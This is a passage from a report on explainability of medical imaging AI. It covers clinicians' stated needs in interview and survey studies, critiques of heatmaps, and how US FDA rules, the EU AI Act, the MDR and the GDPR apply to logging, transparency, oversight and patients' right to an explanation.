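The radiologists were most willing to adopt the explanation they found least useful, apparently because it was the easiest to use. Many felt the plot and the tree were not worth the effort and suggested letting users choose more detail for complex cases.

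The study is weaker evidence that the explanations were useful. The statistical test compared the usefulness ratings with 1, the lowest possible rating, so no rating could count against an explanation. All ten radiologists are among the paper's authors. Only one of them changed a stage after seeing an explanation.

The radiologists also tended to blame the explanation for the AI's faults. When the plots revealed that the AI used an oversimplified rule, such as the distance from the main tumour, the radiologists often took this as a sign of a bad explanation. A developer who keeps only the explanations that users like could therefore remove the ones that expose errors.

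Clinicians also need an explanation of a model's confidence. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* points out that a model's probability shows how strongly it favors an answer, but not how reliable that answer is. Developers can estimate reliability by training several networks separately and comparing their answers. Suppose three networks give one nodule a 90%, 88% and 92% probability of cancer, and another nodule 99%, 98% and 73%. The average is 90% both times, but the second result deserves more caution because the networks disagree more. Networks trained on the same images can still agree on a wrong answer. A hospital can also check whether about 80% of the findings given 80% confidence turn out to be real.

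### Wishes about the system

The Thai radiologists wanted to know how accurate the software was, which findings it was good and bad at, and how it calculated its confidence. They didn't expect to understand the algorithm. The AI experts also wanted to tell users about the training data, including which diseases it covered and how balanced it was.

Radiologists said they learned through use where the software tends to make mistakes, and they rechecked its findings there more carefully. A software update can make this knowledge obsolete without anyone noticing. The radiologists also wanted a quick way to report repeated errors, such as mistaking a nipple shadow or an ECG lead for disease. One AI expert warned that one extra click per task adds up to 100 for a doctor who does the task 100 times.

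Most participants thought doctors more often trusted AI too little than too much. The experiments with wrong advice suggest that doctors may not notice when they trust it too much.

### Radiation oncologists and medical physicists

Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026), in *ROECSG report*, surveyed 80 people who work in radiation oncology, including 37 radiation oncologists and 30 medical physicists. The survey covered how they used AI, how well they understood and trusted it, and what limited its use. Of the 68 who used AI, 60 used it to outline structures on scans and only 16 used it to plan treatments.

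The abstract lists transparency (38%) and validation (31%) as the main barriers to wider use, but these percentages cover only the 42 people whose written comments the researchers could classify. Sixteen of them, a fifth of all respondents, chose to raise transparency, and 13 raised validation. The survey recruited volunteers through a medical physics mailing list and a conference, so it probably overrepresents people interested in AI.

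Sohn and colleagues found that trust correlated with time savings at 0.57 and with self-rated understanding at 0.51, a difference that was not statistically significant. These data don't support their conclusion that trust comes from practical benefits rather than technical understanding.

For *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (2026), Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues interviewed eight oncologists, nine clinical scientists, and 15 radiographers and dosimetrists in England about software that outlines organs at risk. The interviews covered their daily work rather than explanations. Staff were very positive about the software, and one oncologist said they could no longer do without it.

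Clinicians who use software to outline organs may have little need for an explanation because they can see whether an outline follows the edge of an organ and correct it if it doesn't. The oncologist still approves every outline. A treatment plan is harder to judge by eye, so experience with outlining software is a poor guide to what staff will want from planning software.

Neither study reports separately what oncologists and physicists want from an explanation, but their duties suggest some differences. The oncologist has to accept the trade-off between treating the tumour and sparing healthy organs, so she needs to know what the alternatives were. The physicist has to decide whether the software is safe to use, which depends more on its test results, its version and its known failures.

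Physicists also have reason to test software in routine use. In *Parallel/Opposed*, a debate about automated planning, Joseph Harms cites studies in which physicians' preference for AI plans fell by several percentage points between preclinical testing and clinical adoption. He argues that keeping people involved in planning gives them a reason to learn how the system behaves.

The main professional guideline also focuses on testing. The European and American societies ESTRO and AAPM published it in 2024, and it covers the development, clinical validation and reporting of AI models for radiotherapy. Sohn and colleagues recommend that departments use it to validate software locally.

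### Referring physicians

A referring physician usually receives a report and has to decide what to do next. There is little direct evidence about what these physicians want from an explanation. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* reports interviews with two neurologists and four radiologists, too few to show how the needs of the two professions differ.

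Surveys can also encourage a favorable answer. In *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders*, researchers described explainable AI to medical experts, showed them heatmaps of a brain tumour, and asked whether explainability would "build your confidence". A yes shows that the experts liked the idea, but it doesn't show what information they needed.

The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* suggests that an explanation should give the evidence, the uncertainty, the relevant limitations and the link to the immediate decision. For a referring physician, the link to the decision is probably the most important. "Suspicious nodule, 82%" is less helpful than a statement that the radiologist agrees with the software and recommends another scan in three months. The radiology report should also distinguish the software's estimate from the radiologist's judgement.

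### The framework of Savage and colleagues

In 2026, Savage, Sulam, Huang and colleagues published a framework for explainable AI in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*. They set three requirements: technical robustness, fit to the user, and fit to the clinical task.

An explanation should first be technically robust, which means it should identify meaningful features, show how they influence the prediction, and change in a logical way when the image or the model changes. It should also make clear what "important" means. A region is sufficient if the model makes the same prediction from that region alone, and necessary if removing it changes the prediction. When both lungs show pneumonia, either cloudy area may be sufficient and neither necessary, so two correct methods can produce different heatmaps.

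Savage and colleagues cite a test in which radiologists were shown heatmaps from a sham aneurysm detector that found almost no aneurysms. The radiologists performed no worse than they did with heatmaps from a good model, which suggests that the good model's heatmaps gave them little useful information.

The second requirement is that explanations suit the user. Some users prefer a marked image and others prefer structured text, so developers could train the software on users' feedback to adjust the style, detail and timing of its explanations. Simple tasks don't need this, and a box or an outline may be enough for measuring an aneurysm.

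Training the software on radiologists' preferences could teach it to hide the AI's faults if the radiologists dislike plots that reveal them. Savage and colleagues want hospitals to keep checking reliability as the explanations change. A hospital would also have to save the explanation each doctor saw, because two doctors could see different explanations of the same result.

The third requirement, fit to the task, determines what kind of explanation to use:

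- Boxes and outlines suit visual searches, biopsies and surgical planning.
- Measurements and named findings suit staging and decisions that depend on a threshold.
- Similar cases and counterfactual images suit judgements that depend on many features at once, such as estimating a child's age from the bones.

Some tasks need an explanation that gives several kinds of information. For lung cancer staging, a doctor may need to know the locations and sizes of the tumour and any suspicious lymph nodes, and whether the tumour has invaded the lining of the lung.

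The framework also divides the work of adapting explanations to users. Developers build the means of collecting feedback, vendors organise the data and support training on users' preferences, and hospitals lead local implementation, validation and monitoring. This division seems sensible, because a developer can't know how the software performs on a particular hospital's scanners, and a hospital usually can't retrain the model.

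Jin, Li, Fatehi and Hamarneh proposed similar guidelines in 2023, under which an explanation should be understandable, clinically relevant, truthful, informatively plausible and quick to compute. They use "truthful" to mean faithful, and "informatively plausible" to mean that an explanation looks more convincing when the prediction is right than when it is wrong. They tested 16 heatmap methods and judged them unsuitable for clinical use because the methods failed on truthfulness and informative plausibility.

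### Following a radiologist's own reasoning

One way to fit an explanation to radiologists is to copy how they explain findings to each other. For a workshop paper, *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2023) observed seven radiologists and six residents explaining 12 chest X-rays to other radiology practitioners, and divided the explanations into seven parts. In the table below, the middle column follows their simplified example, and the last column adds what software could supply and how to test it.

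| Part | What the radiologist says | What software could supply, and a test |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Points to a blob | A mark on the image; hide the region and rerun the model |
| Finding | It looks hazy, so it may be a ground-glass opacity (a hazy area in the lung) | A named finding with a score; change the score and recalculate the diagnosis |
| Impression | This suggests an infection such as COVID, given the pandemic | A diagnosis and the patient history it used; remove the history and rerun |
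| Next step | Order a follow-up CT | A recommendation with its guideline; change the guideline and rerun |
| Uncertainty | "Might be" | A probability; compare it with outcomes across many patients |
| Alternative | It could be an artefact | A similar case with another diagnosis; check that diagnosis against the records |
| Help with the process | Explains what to check next | A link to the hospital's protocol; check that it is current |

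A typical heatmap covers only the first part. In an example from Kaufman and Kirsh, the software shows a coloured X-ray labelled "pulmonary edema" with a probability of 0.824. The reader has to work out which visible feature suggests fluid in the lungs.

The radiologists gave some information of every kind regardless of the listener's expertise, but Kaufman and Kirsh don't recommend always showing all seven parts. Software could show the region and the finding first, and the rest on request. This would also suit the radiologists who wanted more explanation but less clutter.

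Kaufman and Kirsh didn't build or test such a system. Copying the form of a radiologist's explanation makes the software's explanations more plausible but not more faithful, so the tests in the last column matter more than the wording.

### Whether doctors need explanations at all

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that accuracy should matter more than explanation. For decades, doctors prescribed aspirin because they could see that it helped, even though nobody knew how it worked. If a trial shows that an AI system helps patients, rejecting it because nobody can explain it could deprive them of better care.

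The best reply to the aspirin comparison is that aspirin stays the same from one hospital to the next, while an AI system may perform differently with another scanner, and its developer may update it after the trial. A trial, like other accuracy tests, can also miss a shortcut the system has learned. Those who agree with London can answer that these problems call for more validation, at more hospitals and after each update.

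Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods are useful for studying a model's general behaviour but not for reassuring a doctor about one patient. With a heatmap, the doctor has to guess why a region mattered, and doctors tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend thorough validation instead. Their criticism fits the evidence on heatmaps well, but applies less to a recorded measurement or an independent dose calculation, which a doctor or physicist can check for an individual patient.

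Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should be made with interpretable models rather than black boxes that are explained afterward. She reasoned that a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the original model. The usual objection is that interpretable models are less accurate, and the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* maintains that transparency typically limits performance on complex images. The results for prototype networks and EviScreen suggest that the loss of accuracy can be small or absent, although those systems are only partly interpretable.

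In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want qualified experts to verify a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without having to explain its internal workings. They exclude interpretable models from their criticism and accept that explanation tools can help with debugging.

Their case against post hoc explanations depends partly on defining them as either a second, approximate model or an estimate of which inputs mattered. They argue that if such an explanation were completely faithful, the original model would no longer be a black box. But one common network design allows exact heatmaps, which are completely faithful about where the score came from without showing why.

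Even if verification shows that a system is right for 90% of patients, a radiologist still has to decide whether the patient in front of her is one of the other 10%. *Beyond the algorithm* argues on ethical grounds that this matters most in poorly resourced hospitals, where second opinions are scarce. Explanations would help there only if they exposed errors, which they often don't.

Patients also disagreed in the German focus groups reported in *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*. Some accepted a black box if it had proven superior performance, and about as many did not. Participants wanted developers to disclose the types of training data and the software's accuracy.

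Validation matters more than explanation when a hospital decides whether to buy a system, because an explanation cannot show how often the system is right. An explanation is more useful afterwards, when a doctor disagrees with a result or someone investigates an error.

### Requirements that recur

| Requirement | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Show where the finding is and what it is | The Thai radiologists asked for labelled heatmaps, and six of nine radiologists in the staging study ranked heatmaps first |
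| Give a confidence level and explain what it means | The Thai radiologists asked for this; the gastroenterology review also recommends communicating uncertainty |
| State the system's accuracy, training data and known failures | Thai radiologists and AI experts, and German patients, asked for parts of this |
| Validate the system locally | Validation came up in 13 of 42 comments in the radiotherapy survey; Savage and colleagues make it a duty of hospitals |
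| Keep the first view simple and offer more detail on request | Radiologists in both interview studies wanted simplicity, and those in the staging study suggested adjustable detail |
| Let users report errors quickly | The Thai radiologists called this essential; Savage and colleagues want developers to build it in |
| Test whether the explanation is faithful | This comes from researchers, including Savage and colleagues and Jin and colleagues; the clinicians in these interviews and surveys rarely asked for it |

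## What US and EU regulators require

The United States and the European Union already require some of what clinicians ask for: makers of medical software must tell hospitals how well a product performs and where it may fail. As of October 2026, neither requires the software to explain each mammogram score or radiation plan. The most detailed rules on explaining a single result mainly cover other products. The US rules concern software that doesn't analyse images, while the EU rules concern fully automated decisions and a list of uses such as hiring and credit.

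### US software that escapes the device rules

In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers can sell it without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency's current reading of this exemption is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. Software has to meet all four criteria:

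1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

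The criteria are binding law, but a manufacturer can depart from the nonbinding guidance if its approach satisfies the statute. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA kept many of its earlier policies, so the revision isn't a fundamental deregulation.

Nearly every system that reads scans fails the image criterion. The FDA counts CT, X-ray, ultrasound and MRI as medical images, along with pathology slides and skin photographs taken for a medical purpose. Measuring a nodule counts as analysing an image, as does marking abnormalities and rating their severity, so software that does this on mammograms is a device. Even a prototype network that displayed every similarity and weight behind its score would be a device, because failing one criterion is enough.

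The FDA's examples of devices also include software that uses a patient's CT or MRI scans to create a radiation plan for a professional to review. This software analyses images and produces a specific treatment directive, which the FDA considers more than a recommendation. SAGE would probably count as a device too because it produces a plan, even if its developers argued that its language model receives only text and dose figures. The FDA tolerates software that gives a single recommendation only if just one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, and radiation plans rarely fit that description.

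Systems that work from text are closer to the boundary between device and non-device software. RaR answers questions that describe a scan in words, so a product like it might pass the image criterion. The FDA also doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a guideline-based diagnosis, provided a professional reviews and finalises it. If the same software also analyses the image, it is a device. CEMRAG drafts its reports from the X-ray, so it would be a device even if its drafts looked the same as those summaries.

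Exempt software can also use the output of a device. For example, the FDA accepts "twelve CAD annotations are present", a summary of marks made by detection software, as medical information that exempt software may use. A doctor could trace the exempt software's advice back to that summary and still not know why the detection software made the marks.

The exemption covers only software for health professionals. The American College of Radiology points out that online services that interpret medical images directly for consumers generally remain under FDA jurisdiction.

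### Showing the basis of a recommendation

For software that passes the other criteria, the review criterion decides whether it is exempt. The FDA recommends that developers give the clinician:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the inputs it needs, why they matter and how good they have to be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results
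- relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs.

It also calls for presenting the most important information first, with further detail available, which is close to what radiologists requested in interviews. Sources should be identifiable, for example by a guideline's date or version. A system that cites retrieved documents could meet this part fairly easily if it logs which version of each document it used.

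One example in the guidance shows how much detail the FDA expects. The software reads a patient's record, including her latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and summarise its performance. The FDA still treats it as a device because doctors can't tell which items in the record or report it considers, or which key variables influenced its recommendations. They also lack details about the data, such as whether the validation cases were independent of the training cases and how breast density varied.

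Those key variables come closer than anything else in the guidance to explaining one patient's result. Disclosing them is a condition for exemption from FDA oversight, but a product that analyses images is not exempt even if its manufacturer discloses them.

The guidance also contains no test of faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches how the model reached its output. Suppose the follow-up software used a post hoc method to list breast density and family history as its key variables. The list might satisfy a doctor even if the patient's age had driven the recommendation. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests, but these only check whether doctors understand an explanation.

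The FDA takes automation bias into account when it interprets the review criterion. It distinguishes between following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt, the mistake the British mammogram readers made with unmarked cancers. People have less time to consider other information in an emergency, so the FDA considers that software for time-critical decisions does not meet the criterion, whatever information it displays.

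### US controls on image software

Software that analyses images has to follow the device rules instead. For many types of radiology software, these rules include binding controls on testing and labelling. The controls for triage software, which moves urgent scans up a radiologist's list, appear in the FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020). The label has to describe the compatible scanners and the situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality in certain groups of patients. It also has to summarise the performance tests in detail, with their statistical uncertainty.

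All of this information describes how the product works across many patients. It answers the Thai radiologists' question about what the software is good and bad at, but it doesn't explain why the software flagged a particular scan.

The FDA publishes a summary for most devices it authorises, but these summaries often leave out basic details of how the device was evaluated. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Eric Wu, James Zou and colleagues, 2021) examined the summaries of 130 AI devices authorised from 2015 to 2020. Of these, 59 didn't give the number of patients or images in the evaluation, and only 17 reported that the manufacturer had considered performance in different demographic groups.

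Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) found similar gaps in the public summaries of 692 devices in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*. Only 46.1% of the summaries gave detailed performance results, and 81.6% didn't report the age of the people in the studies. A radiologist therefore often can't use the public summary to check whether the software was tested on patients like hers, though the manufacturer may have given more information to the FDA in confidence or to hospitals that buy the product.

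In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles aren't binding. They encourage manufacturers to communicate a device's purpose, development, performance and limits and, "when available", its logic. A product that can't explain its results can therefore still follow them.

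In January 2025, the FDA published a draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It covers products from development through monitoring after sale and suggests a model card, a short standard summary of the model, its data and its performance. The FDA issued the draft only for comment, and even a final version would be only a recommendation. Neither the joint principles nor the draft requires an explanation for each case.

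Since 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to agree on a plan for future software changes with the FDA, then make those changes without a new application. This lets developers fix known problems faster, but the version that scored a mammogram may be newer than the one the FDA reviewed. The log should therefore record the exact version as well as the product name.

### How imaging software becomes high-risk in the EU

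The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, which include hiring, education, credit and some public services. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, including the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). A system covered by one of those laws is generally high-risk if an outside body must assess the product.

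Imaging software usually qualifies as high-risk through the product route. The MDR puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, and devices in those classes must be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products. A mammogram reader on the EU market is therefore a high-risk AI system, and so is a planning agent that a company sells.

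Different rules may apply to a planning agent that a hospital builds for its own patients. Under certain conditions, the MDR lets hospitals make and use their own devices without a notified body. On the wording of the AI Act, such an agent therefore doesn't seem to become high-risk by the product route. This would be odd, because an in-house agent could have fewer testers and users to notice its errors than a commercial one.

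The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) already applies, although it doesn't mention AI. Manufacturers have to describe a device's performance and remaining risks in its instructions, and report serious incidents. Two of the regulation's other rules are relevant to tracing AI decisions.

Software has to perform repeatably, in line with its intended purpose. Repeatability is easy to check in a mammogram program by scoring the same images twice, but harder to check in a planning agent like SAGE, whose plans can differ from run to run. The agent's manufacturer would probably have to show that the differences stay within clinically acceptable limits.

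The MDR also requires a new device identifier when a change to the software, such as a modified algorithm, alters its performance, its safety or the way it interprets data. An investigator can use the identifier to tell two versions apart if the hospital stored it with the result, but for most software the MDR itself doesn't require hospitals to do that.

### Logs, instructions and oversight

The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to *Article 12* as reproduced, with current dates, on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The log must support traceability suited to the system's purpose. It must help people detect risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system after sale and during use.

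The article does not specifically require logs to include regional scores, retrieved cases or a language model's prompt. A mammogram program could therefore log only the overall score and discard the regional scores that an investigator would need after a missed cancer.

The Act specifies the minimum contents of logs only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. According to DATUREX, a German data protection firm, these logs must include the time of each use, the reference database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. This requirement doesn't apply to a hospital that retrieves past cases to explain a diagnosis, though the hospital would need a very similar record.

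Traceability in the Act also covers more than explaining one decision. Recital 71, part of the introductory text reproduced by SpringLex, connects it to information about how developers built a system and how it performs over its lifetime. A regulator could use such records to find a fault that affects many patients, even if the records don't show why the system produced any one result.

Hospitals have to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Six months is too short for mammography, where a missed cancer may be discovered up to two years later. Some side effects of radiation take even longer to appear. The suitable period should therefore be years in both cases, but a hospital would be safer specifying the number of years in its own policy.

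Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance in particular groups. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", so the article doesn't require manufacturers to add a heatmap or a written explanation of each result.

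If a product has a heatmap, the instructions should tell doctors how to interpret it. A manufacturer could warn that the map gives no independent evidence of disease, and report the map's results in the weight-randomisation test. The Act doesn't name any such test, so a product could formally comply even if nobody has tested its explanation for faithfulness.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Users must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable users to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. A warning in the manual is unlikely to be enough, since even experienced doctors followed wrong advice in experiments.

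The AI Act also requires hospitals to support their staff's understanding of AI. The European Union weakened this duty in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act. Hospitals must now take measures to develop this understanding, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### New dates and a partial compromise

Most of these duties don't apply to imaging devices yet. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026) and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of product safety law. The later date applies to AI in medical devices (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

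Even then, a high-risk system that was on the market before its deadline has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus clarifies that if one unit of a model was on the market before the deadline, later units of the same design are exempt too. A company that sells one copy of a mammogram program in July 2028 can therefore keep selling the unchanged program to other hospitals without meeting the new requirements. This gives manufacturers a reason to delay a major redesign, including one that would improve the logs.

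Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This deadline could cover a lot of hospital software if public hospitals count as public authorities, since public bodies run many European screening programmes.

The EU also considered removing most of these duties from medical devices. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products listed in Section A of its Annex I. For products in Section B, most of the requirements apply only if the product's own legislation includes them. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B as part of a separate revision of the MDR.

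The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* calls the outcome for devices a partial compromise. Devices stay under the AI Act, but the Commission can limit duties that overlap with the MDR. It must specify these limits by 2 August 2027, and Parliament or the Council can block them. The separate MDR revision could still change which section applies to them.

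The Commission may limit the articles on logs, instructions and human oversight, among others, but only where the device rules give equivalent or better protection and overall protection doesn't fall. Risk management is an obvious candidate, because the MDR already requires it. Limiting the logging duty would be harder to justify, since the MDR has no comparable rule on automatic logs. The Commission also can't use this power to limit the hospital's own duty to keep the logs it controls, but that duty is of little use if the manufacturer's software records almost nothing.

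Until August 2028, a hospital that wants a log of each case has to negotiate for it when it buys the software.

### The patient's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of some decisions that organisations make on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output. The explanation must cover the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

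However, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* limits the right to systems "listed in Annex III". A mammogram reader or planning agent that is high-risk only because it is a medical device is not covered by the right. The Omnibus didn't change this. The same limit applies to the AI Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped make a decision about them.

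Some systems may be exceptions, because Annex III of the EU AI Act includes systems that triage patients in emergency care and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. Software that finds a possible brain bleed and moves the scan up the radiologist's list could count as emergency triage. Its maker could reply that the software sorts scans and that staff decide which patient to treat first. A hospital can't be sure which reading is correct until a court or regulator decides.

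The starting date for the right to an explanation is also unclear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus didn't postpone that article. But it did postpone the rules that make Annex III systems high-risk. Those rules now start in December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect before then.

Where Article 86 does apply, it has one advantage for patients over data protection law, which is that they keep the right even when a person is involved in the decision. The right is still modest, since a hospital could explain that software placed a patient in the urgent group and that a doctor agreed because of her symptoms, without saying how the software reached its result. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), published by BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues that explanations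 must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. That is a higher standard than describing the AI's role.

### Automated decisions under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to hospitals since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data, which generally require the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

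When a decision falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 15 entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because an ordinary person couldn't follow either. Explaining how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy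 against the person's right to an explanation.

The Court's example is a counterfactual explanation, in which a company can tell a person that a higher income would have changed their credit score. A hospital could show a patient an altered version of her mammogram that the program no longer rates as suspicious, but she would need help to understand it. The cut-off is easier to explain, because she can understand that her score was just above it.

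Few imaging decisions fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, because a clinician normally makes the final decision. The article can still apply if the clinician's involvement is only a formality. European data protection authorities advise that the clinician needs the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant data. A clinician who routinely approves the software's output without looking at the scan doesn't meet that standard.

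The Court was similarly strict in *SCHUFA*, a 2023 case about a German credit agency. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on it when deciding about a person. A hospital therefore can't rely on a human signature alone if the doctor almost always follows the score.

In MASAI, a radiologist read every examination and could reach a different conclusion from the software, so the decision to recall a woman was probably outside Article 22. But the score alone determined whether one or two radiologists read her images. A woman with only one reader could argue that losing the second was a significant automated decision about her. The trial's results weaken that argument, since AI-supported screening found a larger share of cancers than standard double reading. No court seems to have ruled on such a case.

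A program that cleared low-scoring mammograms without a radiologist would fall much more clearly under GDPR Article 22. A planning agent would fall outside it as long as the physicist and the oncologist genuinely review each plan. When clinicians review a system's output, a record of their first readings, the advice they rejected and the changes they requested would help the hospital prove that the review was real.

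AlgoSoc researchers argue that the GDPR right overshadows Article 86, but most patients who have a scan can use neither. If neither Article 22 nor Article 86 applies, a patient can still ask for a copy of her personal data, which would normally include a stored AI score. The hospital's duty to explain her diagnosis or treatment then comes mainly from national medical law.

### The duties applied to both systems

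The table covers a hospital that buys a mammogram reader like Transpara and a commercial planning agent like SAGE, and whose clinicians review every result. "Pending" means the duty applies from 2 August 2028, with the exemption for older products. The traces are examples of what would meet each duty well, though in several cases less would satisfy the law.

| Duty and source | Status in October 2026 | Trace for the mammogram reader | Trace for the planning agent |
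|---|---|---|---|
| Describe performance and limits (US device rules; MDR) | In force | Test results by patient group, and the kinds of cancer it misses | Test results by tumour site, and how often it misses a goal that another plan could meet |
| Let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation (US exemption) | In force, but neither system qualifies | No trace would earn the exemption | No trace would earn the exemption |
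| Identify the software (MDR) | In force | Identifier and version, stored with each score | Identifier and versions of the agent, language model and planning system |
| Perform repeatably (MDR) | In force | Scores from repeated runs on the same images | Range of doses from repeated runs on the same patient |
| Record events automatically (AI Act, Article 12) | Pending; the Commission may limit it | Overall and regional scores, settings and errors | Prompt, settings received, doses and failed calculations for every attempt |
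| Help users interpret the output (AI Act, Article 13) | Pending; the Commission may limit it | What a score of 10 means, and why a mark may be missing | Which goals the plan misses, and a warning that the written reasoning may not explain the settings |
| Enable human oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | Pending; the Commission may limit it | First reading saved before the marks appear, and a record of rejected advice | A way to stop the agent, and an alert if it submits a plan without a new dose calculation |
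| Keep logs for at least six months (AI Act, Article 26) | Pending | Logs kept beyond the next screening round | Logs kept long enough to investigate late side effects |
| Explain the decision to the patient (AI Act, Article 86) | Doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only as medical devices | None required | None required |
| Explain the logic of an automated decision (GDPR, Articles 15 and 22) | In force for solely automated decisions | None while a radiologist genuinely reads each scan; otherwise the score, the cut-off and what would have changed the result | None while the physicist and oncologist genuinely review each plan |
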